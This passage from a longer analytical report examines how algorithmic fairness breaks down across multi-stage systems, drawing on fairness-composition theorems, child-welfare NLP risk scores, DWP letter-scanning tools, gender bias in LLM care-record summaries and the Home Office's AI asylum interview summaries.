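| People who should not be investigated | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrongly flagged (5%) | 50 | 50 |
| Share whom a flag would push over the threshold | 10% | 30% |
| Wrongly investigated | 5 | 15 |

The final false positive rates are 0.5% and 1.5%. Without the flag, nobody in either group would have faced an investigation, so the agency cannot dismiss the flag's part in the harm, although the flag's developer could reasonably argue that the other scores caused the difference between the groups. Moving the threshold could also change the ratio between the two rates, because it would change who is close enough to the threshold for a flag to matter.

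This result depends on the assumption of independence. People with many other risk points may have longer and more complicated case files, which the model might misread more often. Suppose the flag is wrong for 30 of the 300 people in Group B who are near the threshold, and for 20 of the remaining 700. The overall error rate is still 5%, but the agency now wrongly investigates 30 people instead of 15. At that error rate, the number of people wrongly investigated in either group could be anywhere from 0 to 50, depending on how many of the errors fall on people near the threshold.

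### Components that look unfair on their own

For each group to have five wrongful investigations, the flag would have to be wrong for 5% of Group A and about 1.7% of Group B. Anyone who tested that flag alone would conclude that it was biased against Group A.

Dwork and Ilvento prove a related result for individual fairness, using a school where football trials come before orchestra auditions and students who make the team cannot join the orchestra. Suppose two students are equally good musicians, but one has a 0.8 chance of making the team and the other 0.2. Their chances of reaching the audition are then 0.2 and 0.8. The proposed procedure takes the lowest such chance in the school, here 0.2, divides it by each student's own chance of reaching the audition, and considers the student with that probability. The orchestra therefore always considers the better footballer, but considers the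 other student only a quarter of the time. If it accepts half of those it considers, the final chances are equal:

better footballer: 0.2 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.10

other student: 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.10

Considered alone, the orchestra seems plainly unfair, because it accepts one musician with probability 0.5 and an equally good one with probability 0.125. The adjustment equalises the two students' chances by cutting the second student's from 0.40 to 0.10, and it does nothing for the first. The orchestra must also know every student's chance of making the football team, and this information may be private or belong to another organisation.

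RandomizeThenClassify, another of Dwork and Ilvento's methods, starts with fair components and removes the competition between them. For each person, the system draws one task at random, with the same odds for everyone, and runs only that task's classifier. If the tasks are equally likely to be drawn, Ana and Ben would each have a 0.25 chance of seeing the job advertisement. The website can do this without cooperation between advertisers.

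However, fewer people receive anything under this method. Ana and Ben would see 1.5 advertisements between them on average under the original auction, but only 1 with the random draw. In the student simulation, the method cut the total value of the invitations by about half, and raising every acceptance probability by 10% still left a loss of about 40%. The method suits a single advertising slot much better than a benefits office, which could hardly justify ignoring a sign of suicide risk because a random draw had chosen the tone label instead.

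### Decisions made in sequence

Many pipelines filter people in stages, so those rejected early never reach the later decisions. *Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Strauss and colleagues, 2017) analyses a company that chooses whom to interview and then whom to hire. It uses a version of equal opportunity that lets the company favour qualified minority applicants by a chosen factor, to offset known bias. Under certain assumptions, the factor for the whole process is the product of the factors at the two stages.

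In their example, 90 majority and 10 minority applicants compete for 20 interviews and 2 jobs, with equal shares of each group qualified. Favouring minority applicants by a factor of three at the interview stage gives them 5 interviews and an average of 0.5 jobs. Favouring them by the same factor at the hiring stage instead gives them 2 interviews but the same average of 0.5 jobs. Disadvantages multiply across stages. If each of two stages passes qualified people from one group at 80% of the other group's rate, their overall pass rate is 64% of the other group's.

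This arithmetic works only if the interview stage is fair to people who are qualified for the job itself, but that stage may judge something else. Bower and colleagues mention applicants who could do the job well but have poor CVs because nobody ever advised them. Suppose each group has 100 people who could do the job, and 90 in one group and 60 in the other have good CVs. The company interviews 80% of those with good CVs and nobody else, then hires half of the qualified people it interviews. It hires 36 people from one group and 24 from the other. Each stage still passes an equal-opportunity test by its own standard, because people with good CVs are interviewed at the same rate in both groups, as are qualified interviewees hired. A language model could create the same problem if it assessed tone for an office that needs to assess urgency.

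A later stage cannot always correct unfairness from an earlier one. If only one or two minority applicants reach the interview, the company can hire at most those one or two, however fair or generous its final decision is.

Unfairness can also arise when a later stage compares people with one another. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) describes a company that hires a team and later promotes its best performer. Applicants with similar qualifications have similar chances of joining, and the manager ranks each team fairly. But if the company always places minority members alongside a more qualified majority colleague, perhaps as a mentor, they will seldom win promotion. Dwork and colleagues prove that even two stages, each fair on its own, can produce an arbitrarily large gap between similar people. In their starkest case, a company picks one of several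 fixed teams at random, then gives everyone on it top marks if it is one particular team and zero otherwise. Everyone has the same chance of selection and teammates always get equal marks, but two equally able people on different teams can expect opposite results.

A limited supply can make a system unfair without any bad intention. Dwork and Ilvento imagine a bank that fairly sorts loan applications into categories by the chance of repayment. Its staff then work through the applications in a spreadsheet ordered by surname. If the money runs out, applicants named Adams or Alvarez are more likely to get loans than those named Zhang or Zou.

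A rule that scores each person without regard to the others avoids this problem. The benefits office's 50-point threshold is such a rule, but a daily list of the 40 highest scores would not be. For other cases, Dwork and colleagues propose that the designers of the first stage should know what kinds of scoring later stages may use. They can then choose groups so that similar people have similar chances of landing in groups that the later stage will treat alike. Later managers keep some freedom to change their policies, which they would lose if the whole pipeline were fixed at once.

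An evaluation of the whole pipeline would detect the gap between teams, but it can still miss unfairness if it averages over everyone who applied. Suppose two applicants, Alice and Bob, differ by 0.1 in ability, so their chances may differ by at most 10 percentage points. Each has a 10% chance of being hired. If hired, Alice has a 90% chance of promotion and Bob has a 10% chance. Their chances of being hired and then promoted are therefore 9% and 1%, a gap of 8 points, which is within the limit. But if both are hired, their chances of promotion differ by 80 points. Tests therefore need to specify whose chances they compare.

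### Fairness across a recommender system

Hsu, DiCiccio and colleagues (2025), in *From Models to Systems*, apply the same concern to recommender systems, which choose the posts, products or jobs that a website shows its users. These systems usually have several stages. A retrieval stage selects candidates from a large collection, scoring models predict how a user will respond to each one, and a serving stage combines the predictions to choose what to show. Hsu and colleagues measure fairness by the benefit each group of users finally receives, and show formally that testing each model separately has limits when groups want different things.

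In an invented example, users click on Item A with probability 0.5 and share it with probability 0.1. For Item B, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.3. The models predict these probabilities perfectly for every user. The system gives clicks a weight of 0.8 and shares a weight of 0.2, so it scores A at 0.42 and B at 0.22 and shows A. That suits users who value clicks and shares in those proportions. Users whose preferences match the reverse weights get a benefit of 0.18 from A, when B would have given them 0.28. Tests of prediction accuracy would not reveal this problem, because the predictions contain no errors.

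Changing the weights might help, but only if B gets past the retrieval stage. *From Models to Systems* (2024), the earlier version of the paper, points out that the designers may have optimised retrieval for a different response from the one that matters later. If retrieval selects only items that attract many clicks, the serving stage never receives B.

To reduce such gaps, Hsu and colleagues use Bayesian optimisation, which tries some settings, measures the resulting benefit and the gap between groups, and uses those results to choose which settings to try next. This is practical when nobody can write down how all the stages interact, but it requires a way to measure what users value. The experiments used simulated differences in preference, so they are better evidence that the method can work than of how large the gaps are on real websites.

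### How far the theorems reach

Dwork and Ilvento's theorems rule out a general guarantee that fair components will make a fair system. They prove that for almost any pair of tasks, some fair classifiers combine into an unfair system, but they don't establish how many do. Some combinations do stay fair. If two independent, individually fair classifiers each give everyone at least a 50% chance of a positive result, combining them with OR keeps the difference between any two people's chances within the permitted limit. In the investigation example, both groups would have had equal numbers of wrongful investigations if equal shares of each had been near the threshold and errors had been independent. *Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach* (2023) cites a study of multi-component recommenders in which making individual components fairer could improve the fairness of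 the whole system. Testing and improving components is therefore still worthwhile, though it cannot establish whether the whole system is fair.

The theorems' assumptions also differ from conditions in most offices. Individual fairness concerns probabilities, while a fixed threshold gives a claimant with 49 points no chance of a phone call and a claimant with 50 points a certainty of one. Unless that single point reflects the greatest possible difference between the two claimants, the rule is unfair by this definition even on its own. Theorems about combining individually fair components therefore have little direct bearing on such a rule, although the arithmetic of the threshold example still applies.

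Many of the calculations also treat the components' errors as independent. In the benefits office, one model produces both the label and the flag from the same letter, so a misreading could affect both. Shared errors could make a disparity larger or smaller. For instance, if two classifiers always agreed, joining them by AND or OR would give the same result as using either one alone.

Conversely, group measures can indicate a problem even when composition has brought people's chances closer together. Suppose everyone in one group has a 0.75 chance of acceptance, while half of another group has a chance of 1 and half has 0.5. The averages are equal. After two independent attempts, the average chance of at least one acceptance is 93.75% in the first group and 87.5% in the second, so a test of equal averages fails. Yet every difference between individuals has shrunk or stayed the same. Whether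 this counts as a new unfairness depends on which definition of fairness one accepts, and that choice can't be settled mathematically.

The mathematics also cannot show how often real pipelines produce harmful gaps. Measuring this requires records of actual decisions, such as those from child-welfare scoring, which include both the upstream scores and what officials did with them.

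## Case notes and letters as inputs to welfare risk scores

In the United States, a child welfare case usually begins with a referral, in which a teacher, doctor, relative or neighbour reports a concern about a child. A call screener decides whether the agency should investigate. If it does, a caseworker visits the family and decides whether to offer services, and a court may later order the agency to remove the child from home. Caseworkers write notes throughout, and these are usually still on file when someone refers the family again. Many agencies also give screeners a risk score, based mostly on structured records such as the number of earlier referrals. The notes contain far more detail, so adding them to the score seems an obvious improvement.

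### From case notes to a risk score

Field, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Examining risks of racial biases in NLP tools for child protective services*, tested this idea with 3.1 million notes from one unnamed county, written between about 2010 and 2020. The county already had a tool that scored each referred child from 1 to 20. The score estimated how likely the child was to be placed outside the home within two years if the agency investigated.

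The researchers rebuilt the score from past records, first without the notes and then with them. The version without notes used 818 structured features covering demographics, earlier welfare contact, county prison, juvenile probation and behavioural health. For the version with notes, they collected notes from the previous year that mentioned the child's first name. They trained an upstream model to identify which of 10,000 words were associated with later placement, then kept the 500 words with the strongest positive association and the 500 with the strongest negative association. They gave the frequencies of these 1,000 words, weighted to favour distinctive ones, and the 818 structured features to a downstream random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees.

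These methods are older than chatbots. The researchers also tried RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, but it predicted less well than the random forest and could process only the last 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a child's notes. Current models can process a whole file, so the effects could be much larger or smaller today.

The test data contained 14,417 cases, each representing one child in one referral, and 4,133 of them had notes. The researchers classed the highest-scoring 25% as high risk because the county had used that share for mandatory investigation. A false positive was a child in that group who did not enter a placement within two years.

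| Cases | Features | False positive rate | False negative rate | Black-white gap in false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Structured only | 19.6% | 44.0% | 1.09 points |
| All | Structured and notes | 19.5% | 43.6% | 0.35 points |
| With notes | Structured only | 31.8% | 40.5% | 2.72 points |
| With notes | Structured and notes | 40.3% | 29.8% | 6.17 points |

Across all cases, adding the notes changed accuracy little and narrowed the racial gap. But among children who had notes, the false positive rate rose from 33.4% to 43.6% for Black children and from 30.7% to 37.4% for white children. The score with notes also missed fewer of the children who later entered a placement.

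Field and colleagues explain that the model treated the mere presence of notes as a sign of risk. Children with notes received higher scores on average whether or not they later left home. Only families with earlier agency contact have notes, so the new features partly duplicated the record of that contact.

The two racial gaps moved in opposite directions because the threshold always selects a quarter of all cases, so each additional child with notes who rose above it displaced a child without notes. The published rates imply that the share of children with notes above the threshold rose from about 37% to 46%, while the share of other children fell from about 20% to 16.5%. Among children without notes, the false positive rate fell from roughly 16.5% to 12.5% for Black children and from 14.6% to 12% for white children. The overall gap therefore narrowed because of changes among children without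 notes.

### Whether the notes added racial bias

Field and colleagues report little evidence that the notes added racial bias to risk prediction, and several of their measures support this. The notes slightly reduced the gap between the shares of Black and white children above the threshold, from 3.2 to 2.7 percentage points. They also improved the model's ranking of children by risk, and among cases with notes, the improvement was larger for Black children. In those cases, the false negative rate fell by 12 points for Black children and 9 for white children.

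Their conclusion is fair for the county's referrals as a whole, but it is too reassuring for families the agency already knows. In the test data, adding the notes wrongly put about 145 more Black children and 105 more white children above the threshold, from groups of almost equal size. A county that required investigations above the threshold would have visited those children's families because of the new features, and lower scores for families without notes would not have helped the families it visited.

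Whether the fall in false negatives makes up for this depends partly on whether an investigation protects a child or puts a family through a frightening inquiry that finds nothing. The outcome measure, placement, is also imperfect because officials and courts decide it. If they remove Black children more readily than other children in similar circumstances, some of the "correct" predictions reproduce that bias. Field and colleagues acknowledge this problem and warn against treating their result as proof that notes are free of racial bias. They consider repeated investigation of known families, loss of privacy and loss of transparency more pressing risks.

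The wording of the notes differed by race. For example, notes about Black families more often used "whooped" where others used "spanked". Some of this language came from the families, since caseworkers often quote the people they interview. A model that counts words treats "whooped" and "spanked" as separate features even when they describe the same act. The study does not establish whether such differences caused the wider gap in false positives.

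### How a missed name could affect a placement

Child welfare agencies are more interested in tools that find information in notes than in tools that turn notes into scores. One such tool is named entity recognition, which marks the names of people and places in a text. Field and colleagues tested four versions on the names of clients in the county's records, counting only names that actually appeared in the notes. Every version found a smaller share of Black clients' names. The results for full names in notes from open cases were:

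| Tool | Black clients' names found | White clients' names found | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaCy | 72.9% | 78.0% | 5.1 points |
| NLTK | 78.6% | 83.2% | 4.6 points |
| FlairNLP, trained on CoNLL | 97.2% | 98.9% | 1.7 points |
| FlairNLP, trained on OntoNotes | 94.7% | 96.8% | 2.1 points |

SpaCy's gap grew to 11.3 points with first names alone. The most accurate tool had the smallest gap, but it still missed 2.8% of Black clients' names and 1.1% of white clients' names, making it about two and a half times as likely to miss a Black client's name. The tools tended to miss uncommon spellings and names that are also ordinary words, such as Precious or Ruby.

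A missed name could matter if a court orders an agency to remove a child at short notice. The caseworker needs to find a relative who can take the child, but the official list of family members may be out of date. A tool could search years of notes and list possible carers. The caseworker can easily discard a wrong name from that list, but has no way of noticing if the tool has left out a grandmother called Precious because it failed to recognise her name. The child may then go to strangers or a group home although the grandmother was willing to help.

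Field and colleagues describe this harm as a possibility and did not observe it. They tested the tools on people already in the county's records, while an agency would mainly want to find people who are not in them. But the racial difference is clearer in the name finder's results than in the risk score, even though a name finder looks less threatening than a system that predicts danger.

A related tool works out which words refer to the same person or thing, so it can identify, for example, whether a parent or a child has a drug problem. One version, trained on the county's own notes, found slightly more of the problems mentioned in notes about Black families and slightly more of the treatments mentioned in notes about white families. This could make Black families look riskier and white families look better supported. But the test used only 80 notes, and the overall difference in performance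 was not statistically significant.

### What case notes record and leave out

Caseworkers write notes for use in their own work, not as neutral data for a later model. *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems* (Saxena, Moon and colleagues, 2023) examined 12,391 notes about 462 families at an agency in the Midwest. Caseworkers who worked with parents trying to get their children back wrote these notes to record the parents' progress, account for their own work and support recommendations to the district attorney's office. The study used these notes because investigators' notes mostly recorded "perceived" risks from first meetings.

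The notes described drug use, mental illness and domestic violence, but also problems caused by the welfare system. Parents waited for court-ordered services, or struggled to fit appointments and supervised visits around a full-time job. One mother feared that another psychological evaluation would only lead to more medication for her son. Parents have little power to refuse such services. A caseworker may record a refusal as poor cooperation, which one common risk assessment counts against the family. The more services a family receives, the more the agency writes about it, so a score built on those notes could partly measure how closely officials had watched the family.

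Saxena and colleagues also found that risks rose and fell during a case, for example when a parent lost a home but gained help from relatives. A score calculated at one moment cannot reflect these changes. The researchers advise against using case notes to predict maltreatment, though the notes they studied described parents' strengths in some detail. In the county that Field and colleagues studied, adding notes did not lower the average score of children who stayed at home, even though the model included 500 words associated with a lower chance of placement.

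Omissions from a case note may be harder to discover. The note gives the parent's account only as the caseworker understood it, and families typically don't know what their notes contain and can't contest them. By contrast, a parent may at least know that a criminal record is on file.

Notes can also contain the decision that a model is supposed to predict. In a separate test, Field and colleagues used notes written during the current investigation to predict whether the agency would accept a family for services. With the notes, the model scored an accepted family above one that was not accepted 86% of the time, up from 77% without them. The most heavily weighted words included forms of "decision", "hearing" and "service", which suggests that the model was partly relying on caseworkers' explanations of choices they had already made. An agency that saw only the improved accuracy might wrongly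 conclude that the model had become better at predicting those choices in advance.

Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare*, found little predictive value in either notes or formal assessments. They tried to predict which children would not return to their parents. The best model using assessment scores was right in 86.4% of cases but identified only 16.7% of the children who did not return. Its overall accuracy was high despite this failure because most children did return. The best model using topics from the notes identified 35.7% of those who did not. Tossing a coin would have identified half, although it would also have raised many more false alarms. The samples were small, at 277 families or fewer, and a topic model discards much of a note's content.

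Structured assessments may not be a better source than notes. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* compared scores from the Washington Assessment of Risk Model, a questionnaire that more than 30 states have adopted, with what the same caseworkers had written about a family's risk, and found significant discrepancies. An agency that removed notes from its model would still have to check how staff filled in the forms.

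### How caseworkers respond to scores

The effect of a wrong score depends on what the screener does with it. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyzes transcripts of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams discussed 207 referrals. The county gave randomly chosen teams access to a risk score from 1 to 20. The score used 460 predictors from past records and no information from the current report. Teams with access were supposed to discuss the referral first, then look at the score and make a final decision.

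Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores, especially when the scores supported what they already thought. They largely ignored scores in the middle. One called a score of 12 "a very neutral number for me", and another found such scores useless. The screen also gave the predicted chance of placement for each score, which was below 5% for scores under 9 and 35% for a score of 20. Staff discussed only the score, so they may not have realised that most children with the highest score would stay at home.

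When a score contradicted their judgement, caseworkers usually found reasons to discount it. They said it gave too much weight to old cases or to parents' drinking, or could not take account of a recent divorce. In one case they decided against investigating despite a score of 19, because the concerns were in the past and the agency had already looked into them. Some of these explanations were guesses, as few staff knew how the tool worked. But their concern about old cases fits Field and colleagues' model, in which a family's file raised its score almost regardless of the outcome.

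Eiermann and colleagues found only two referrals in which a score changed the decision. In both, a high score (16 and 20) led a team that had planned no action to have the case investigated. They found no significant association between scores and decisions in a regression, but the small number of referrals made the estimate imprecise. Its margin of error included odds of an investigation about three times as high at a score of 20 as at a score of 1. The tool was also new, and staff knew that researchers were recording them.

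*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) did find an effect in a larger trial, which covered 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors there received a score alongside the usual case records. Access to the score increased foster placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. It also reduced later referrals for maltreatment, and there was no evidence that it widened racial disparities. Both studies suggest that extreme scores matter most, but the Northampton County supervisors acted on them far more often than the Colorado teams did.

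Experience may explain some of the variation between workplaces. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that newer call screeners' decisions followed the risk score more closely than those of colleagues who had made such decisions before the tool arrived. An agency with high staff turnover could therefore come to depend more on its score without changing any rule.

Evidence on race is also mixed. An earlier study by Cheng and colleagues found that decisions based only on the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a score used in Pennsylvania, would have been racially biased, and that call screeners reduced the disparity by overriding it. Rittenhouse (2026) found that introducing the same tool reduced Black-white disparities in both screening and home removals. These findings are compatible because Cheng and colleagues compared the tool alone with the tool plus staff,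 while Rittenhouse compared decisions before and after the tool was introduced. In *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact*, Eiermann (2024) found that using risk models during investigations reduced confirmed maltreatment by about 1% across 121 counties in eight states, mainly among lower-risk children and among Hispanic and Black children.

None of this shows that staff would correct the errors that notes introduce. In the county that Field and colleagues studied, adding notes raised the average score of children with notes who stayed at home from 11.2 to 13.2. The Colorado teams would probably have ignored such a change in the middle of the scale. But where an agency requires an investigation above a fixed score, as that county had done, the same rise can push a child over the threshold and lead to an investigation even if the screener would have ignored the change.

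### Letters and messages to a benefits office

DWP, the UK benefits department, uses its letter and message tools to find people who need help. When these tools make a mistake, someone usually misses a chance of support, whereas a false positive in child welfare can lead to an unwanted investigation.

DWP's letter scanner converts each letter, including any handwriting, into machine-readable text and removes personal details. The language model BART then looks for signs of eight kinds of vulnerability, such as domestic abuse or drug misuse, by turning each label into a short statement and estimating whether the letter implies it. An analytics team checks the resulting daily list before passing cases to the staff who handle the benefit. An error in reading handwriting could affect every later step. A sentence like "I can't keep doing this" might also not clearly imply any of the eight labels.

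DWP has not published how often the scanner makes mistakes. It names the measures it used in testing, which would capture both false alarms and missed cases, but gives no results. It reports that the model handled its test set "without failure", but the synthetic letters in that set may be clearer than real ones from people in distress. Staff who check the daily list can spot false alarms, but finding missed letters would require a sample that includes letters the scanner did not flag, and DWP mentions no such sample. Removing personal details protects privacy, but it means the scanner's output alone can't be used to compare errors between groups. DWP could still make the comparison by using each document's number to find the claimant's record.

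DWP does publish error rates for its simpler journal tool. If one message in a hundred is urgent, the 2024 rates imply that the tool flags about 104,000 messages a month, of which 88,000 are false alarms, and misses about 4,000 urgent ones. Case managers still review unflagged messages, so they see the urgent ones the tool missed, but later. DWP says it considered large language models for this task but does not currently use them.

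DWP acknowledges that non-standard spelling may lead to inaccurate predictions. When preparing the data, the tool's developers also removed very rare words, which probably included many misspellings. The tool may therefore be more likely to miss urgent messages from people with dyslexia or limited English. DWP does not break its overall figures down by group, so they cannot be used to confirm this.

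Claimants have little chance of spotting such errors. The Independent reported that DWP does not tell people about the letter scanner and that, according to an internal assessment, they "do not need to know" about their involvement. DWP lists no appeal route for the scanner because, it says, the output does not affect awards. In November 2026, DWP was testing a separate model to select Universal Credit claims for review, with staff making all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). If DWP ever gave such a model the labels from claimants' letters, a request for help could lead to an investigation.

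## AI summaries read by officials who decide cases

The caseworkers in Colorado could discount a risk score because they had just discussed the referral it concerned. An official who starts a case by reading an AI summary may know nothing else about it yet. UK officials now use such summaries when deciding asylum claims and sorting reports about people who work with children. A summary can mislead them even if every sentence in it is true.

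### How a true summary can mislead

A good summary leaves out what the reader doesn't need, but the model writing it may not have been told what the reader has to decide. The benefits office's summary kept the man's reason for missing his appointment and the lack of evidence, which matter for checking an absence, but it omitted "I can't keep doing this", the strongest sign in the letter that he might be in danger.

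A summary can also weaken a letter's wording. The man wrote that he had told the office twice and nobody had answered. In the summary he "complains of unanswered letters", which is true but makes the office's failure sound like his grievance. The summary also began with the missed appointment, whereas his letter began with the hospital, so the official learned what he had done wrong before learning why.

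Summaries can easily lose a speaker's doubt because hedges take up space. Suppose an asylum applicant is asked when police detained her and says, "I think it was March, but I was ill and lost track of the days." A summary might record only that police detained her in March. If a letter from her brother gives the month as May, an official who reads only the summary sees two conflicting accounts and may start to doubt the rest of her story, whereas the transcript would show that she was unsure of the date.

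### Why the reader cannot detect an omission

Suppose two letters differ only in a sentence that the summary leaves out. The official receives the same summary for both and cannot tell the letters apart from it alone.

An official who knew how often the model left something out could at least estimate the risk across many cases. Suppose 200 of 1,000 letters mention a recent hospital stay, and the model omits it from 10% of those summaries. If the model never invents a stay, 820 summaries contain no mention of one, and 20 of these come from people who reported one:

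P(in the letter | not in the summary) = 20 ÷ 820 = 2.4%

If the model omitted 30% of the stays, the figure would be 60 ÷ 860, or 7%. A manager could use this figure to decide whether the tool is good enough, but it would not help anyone identify the 20 letters. An office also can't learn the omission rate from the summaries, because someone has to read the originals to find what is missing.

False statements are easier to catch than omissions because they may contradict something else on the page, but the model that checked Singh and Pawar's financial reports caught only about half of the planted errors in the final text. An omission usually gives a checker nothing to examine, although a careful reader may notice a gap, such as a hospital admission with no stated cause.

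### Care records with the gender changed

Omissions do more harm if they fall mainly on one group. Rickman (2025) tested for this in *Evaluating gender bias in Large Language Models in long-term care*, using records from a London local authority. Social workers had written a short portrait of each older person's care needs between 2010 and 2020. Rickman turned each portrait into a counterfactual pair, two versions that were identical except for the person's gender.

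Llama 3, a language model from Meta, first copied each record, correcting its spelling and punctuation, then wrote a version with the gender changed. Rickman discarded pairs whose sentences did not match in number and length. He also removed records in which changing the gender would alter the situation, such as those mentioning domestic violence or a mastectomy. This left 617 pairs, about people with an average age of 82.5.

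Four models then summarised both versions of each record at six maximum lengths, producing 29,616 summaries. Google's T5 and Meta's BART (which DWP adapted for its letter tools) date from 2019, and Llama 3 and Google's Gemma date from 2024. Because the paired records contained the same facts, any consistent difference between their summaries had to come from the summarising model.

Gemma showed the largest differences. It wrote 3,702 summaries about women and the same number about men, with these word counts:

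| Words in Gemma's summaries | About women | About men |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health terms | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Mental health terms | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "disabled" | 1 | 18 |
| "despite" | 753 | 478 |
| "text" | 5,042 | 2,726 |

The high count for "text" reflects a habit of phrasing. Gemma often opened a woman's summary with a remark that the text described her needs, whereas it opened a man's with the needs themselves. "Despite" usually introduced a statement that a woman was managing well in spite of her impairments. Some of the pairs show how much this could change a reader's impression:

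| Summary of the man's record | Summary of the woman's record |
|---|---|
| Treated for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19" after a fall | Admitted after a fall and "subsequent health complications" |
| Reassessed after "a serious fall and fractured bone in his neck" | The text describes her "current situation and her healthcare needs" |
| Has "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility" | Is "independent and able to maintain her personal care" |
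| "Mr Smith is a disabled individual" | "Mrs. Smith is a wheelchair user" |

The wheelchair example arguably favours the woman, because "wheelchair user" is more precise than "disabled individual". In the other three examples, a manager deciding whom to visit first would probably choose the man.

Rickman also checked whether Gemma had invented illnesses for men or left them out for women. He searched all four models' summaries for 54 medical terms and compared the results with the original records. The models had about 1.6 million opportunities to add a diagnosis that was not in the record, and he found 18 cases, 11 of them in summaries about women. The gender gap therefore came mainly from omissions, and a check for false statements alone would have missed nearly all of it.

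The average gap was small. Gemma used about one extra physical health term for every five or six summaries of men. But averages are a poor guide to harm, because most omitted details make no difference and a few, such as a broken neck, could decide the case.

The older models' summaries differed by gender less consistently. In one pair, BART added a sentence saying that the woman "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs", but nothing equivalent for the man. It used "unwise" 12 times for women and 5 times for men, but the difference was not statistically significant. Rickman points out that even one such sentence could influence a care professional.

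Llama 3's summaries showed no significant gender difference in sentiment, themes or individual words. This is good evidence that a summarising model need not treat women and men differently, though it doesn't mean that every pair of summaries matched. These models choose words partly at random, so either summary in a pair can omit an important fact by chance. Llama 3 had also prepared the paired records, so a test on pairs written by people would be a useful check.

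All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so these results may not apply to the models organisations use in late 2026. The records were also short, at 200 to 500 words, while a real care file can cover decades. Rickman did not measure any care decisions. He expects summaries to be most useful to people who don't know a case, such as a manager allocating work or a social worker taking over a file, and thinks an in-person assessment would correct some false impressions but not all. That seems reasonable for people who get an assessment, but a summary that puts someone lower in the queue would also delay the correction.

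### Measuring the tone of a summary

Counting words is laborious, so an organisation might prefer to test its summaries with a sentiment tool, a model that scores how positive or negative a text is. Rickman tried three and dropped one, based on the DistilBERT model, because it gave significantly different scores to the original records and to copies that differed only in gender. The tool's own bias would have looked like bias in the summaries.

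Scores from the remaining tools, SiEBERT and Regard, were barely correlated across the summaries (0.09, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one). As summaries got longer, Regard rated them as more positive and SiEBERT as more negative. SiEBERT was trained on sources such as reviews and tweets, and Regard on data for studying prejudice, so neither was designed for care records. Both tools did rate Gemma's summaries as more positive about women than about men.

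Councils allocate care according to need, so a cheerful account of a woman who manages "despite" dementia may get her less help than a bleak account of a man with the same symptoms. If a downstream system treated positive sentiment as a sign of low need, it would assign different levels of care to people whose summaries differed only in phrasing. With a correlation of 0.09, the choice of sentiment tool would also change which people the system ranked as most in need.

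### Asylum interviews at the Home Office

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, interviews people who claim asylum and uses the transcript when it decides whether they can stay. A transcript can exceed 50 pages. The Asylum Case Summarisation tool shortens it for the decision maker, and a second tool, Asylum Policy Search, finds and summarises official information about conditions in the applicant's country. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 investigation by the digital rights group Open Rights Group, reports that both tools run on OpenAI's GPT-4o. According to the group, all asylum caseworkers have had the policy tool since July 2025 and the summary tool since April 2026.

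The main evidence for the summary tool comes from a pilot described in the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). Between May and October 2024, decision makers in two units logged 334 cases with summaries and 95 without. Those with summaries spent 23 minutes (32%) less reviewing each transcript, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. Of the 26 people who answered a survey, 77% felt that the summary helped them understand a case quickly and 65% wanted to keep using the tool. The Home Office also sampled decisions from both groups and found that similar proportions met its quality standard.

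These are real benefits for staff who read long accounts of persecution all day and for applicants waiting for an answer. But technical specialists checked every summary for accuracy before a decision maker saw it, and they removed the 9% that had inaccuracies or missing information. Those cases went ahead without a summary. The quality result therefore applies only to summaries that had passed this check. The pilot provides no evidence about what happens when a decision maker reads a faulty summary, which can now happen because the specialists no longer check every one.

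The quality measure was also weak. The evaluation does not give the number of decisions in its sample, and the reviews may have been unreliable. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026) describes the Home Office's second-level checks, in which senior caseworkers assess the specialists who assess decisions. Only 38% of these checks on decisions were satisfactory in the year to October 2025, up from the year before, when the pilot took place. Reviewers who often misjudge ordinary decisions might not notice that a summary had made one slightly worse.

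The pilot's designers left out references from the summary to the transcript to keep the tool technically simple. Some users said this reduced the time the tool saved, presumably because they had to search the transcript for the relevant passage. Only 42% of survey respondents felt the summary gave them the right amount of information, and 23% of users were not fully confident in it.

### What 203 checks can show

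After the wider rollout, the Home Office reviewed a sample of summaries instead of every one. The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* (2026) reports that Home Office experts checked 203 summaries between April and July 2026 and that 22% failed an initial assessment. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, cites a freedom of information response showing 139 passes and 45 failures, with the other 19 summaries unexplained.

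If the 203 summaries were a random sample, the failure rate among all summaries would probably lie between 17% and 28%. If all 19 unexplained cases had failed, the rate in the sample would be 32%. In a second stage of review, 30 of 56 summaries failed. If this stage was a closer look at doubtful cases from the first, the confirmed failures would be 30 of 203, or 15%, the figure Open Rights Group uses. If the 56 were a fresh random sample, the rate would be 54%. The Home Office hasn't published its procedure, so the lower figure is plausible but not certain.

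All of these rates exceed the pilot's 9%. The experts may now apply a different standard, and they may have picked difficult cases on purpose, so the higher rates don't necessarily mean that the tool has got worse.

Open Rights Group criticises the Home Office for checking only 0.3% of summaries. That percentage comes from dividing the 203 summaries experts checked by an estimated 70,000 cases, an estimate that may well be too high. Tuckett reports that fewer than 50,000 claims were awaiting a first decision in November 2025. In *Asylum: Artificial Intelligence*, the Home Office minister Alex Norris (2026) told Parliament on 28 April that the summary tool was "not yet fully operational". If the true number of summaries were 20,000, the experts would have checked 1%.

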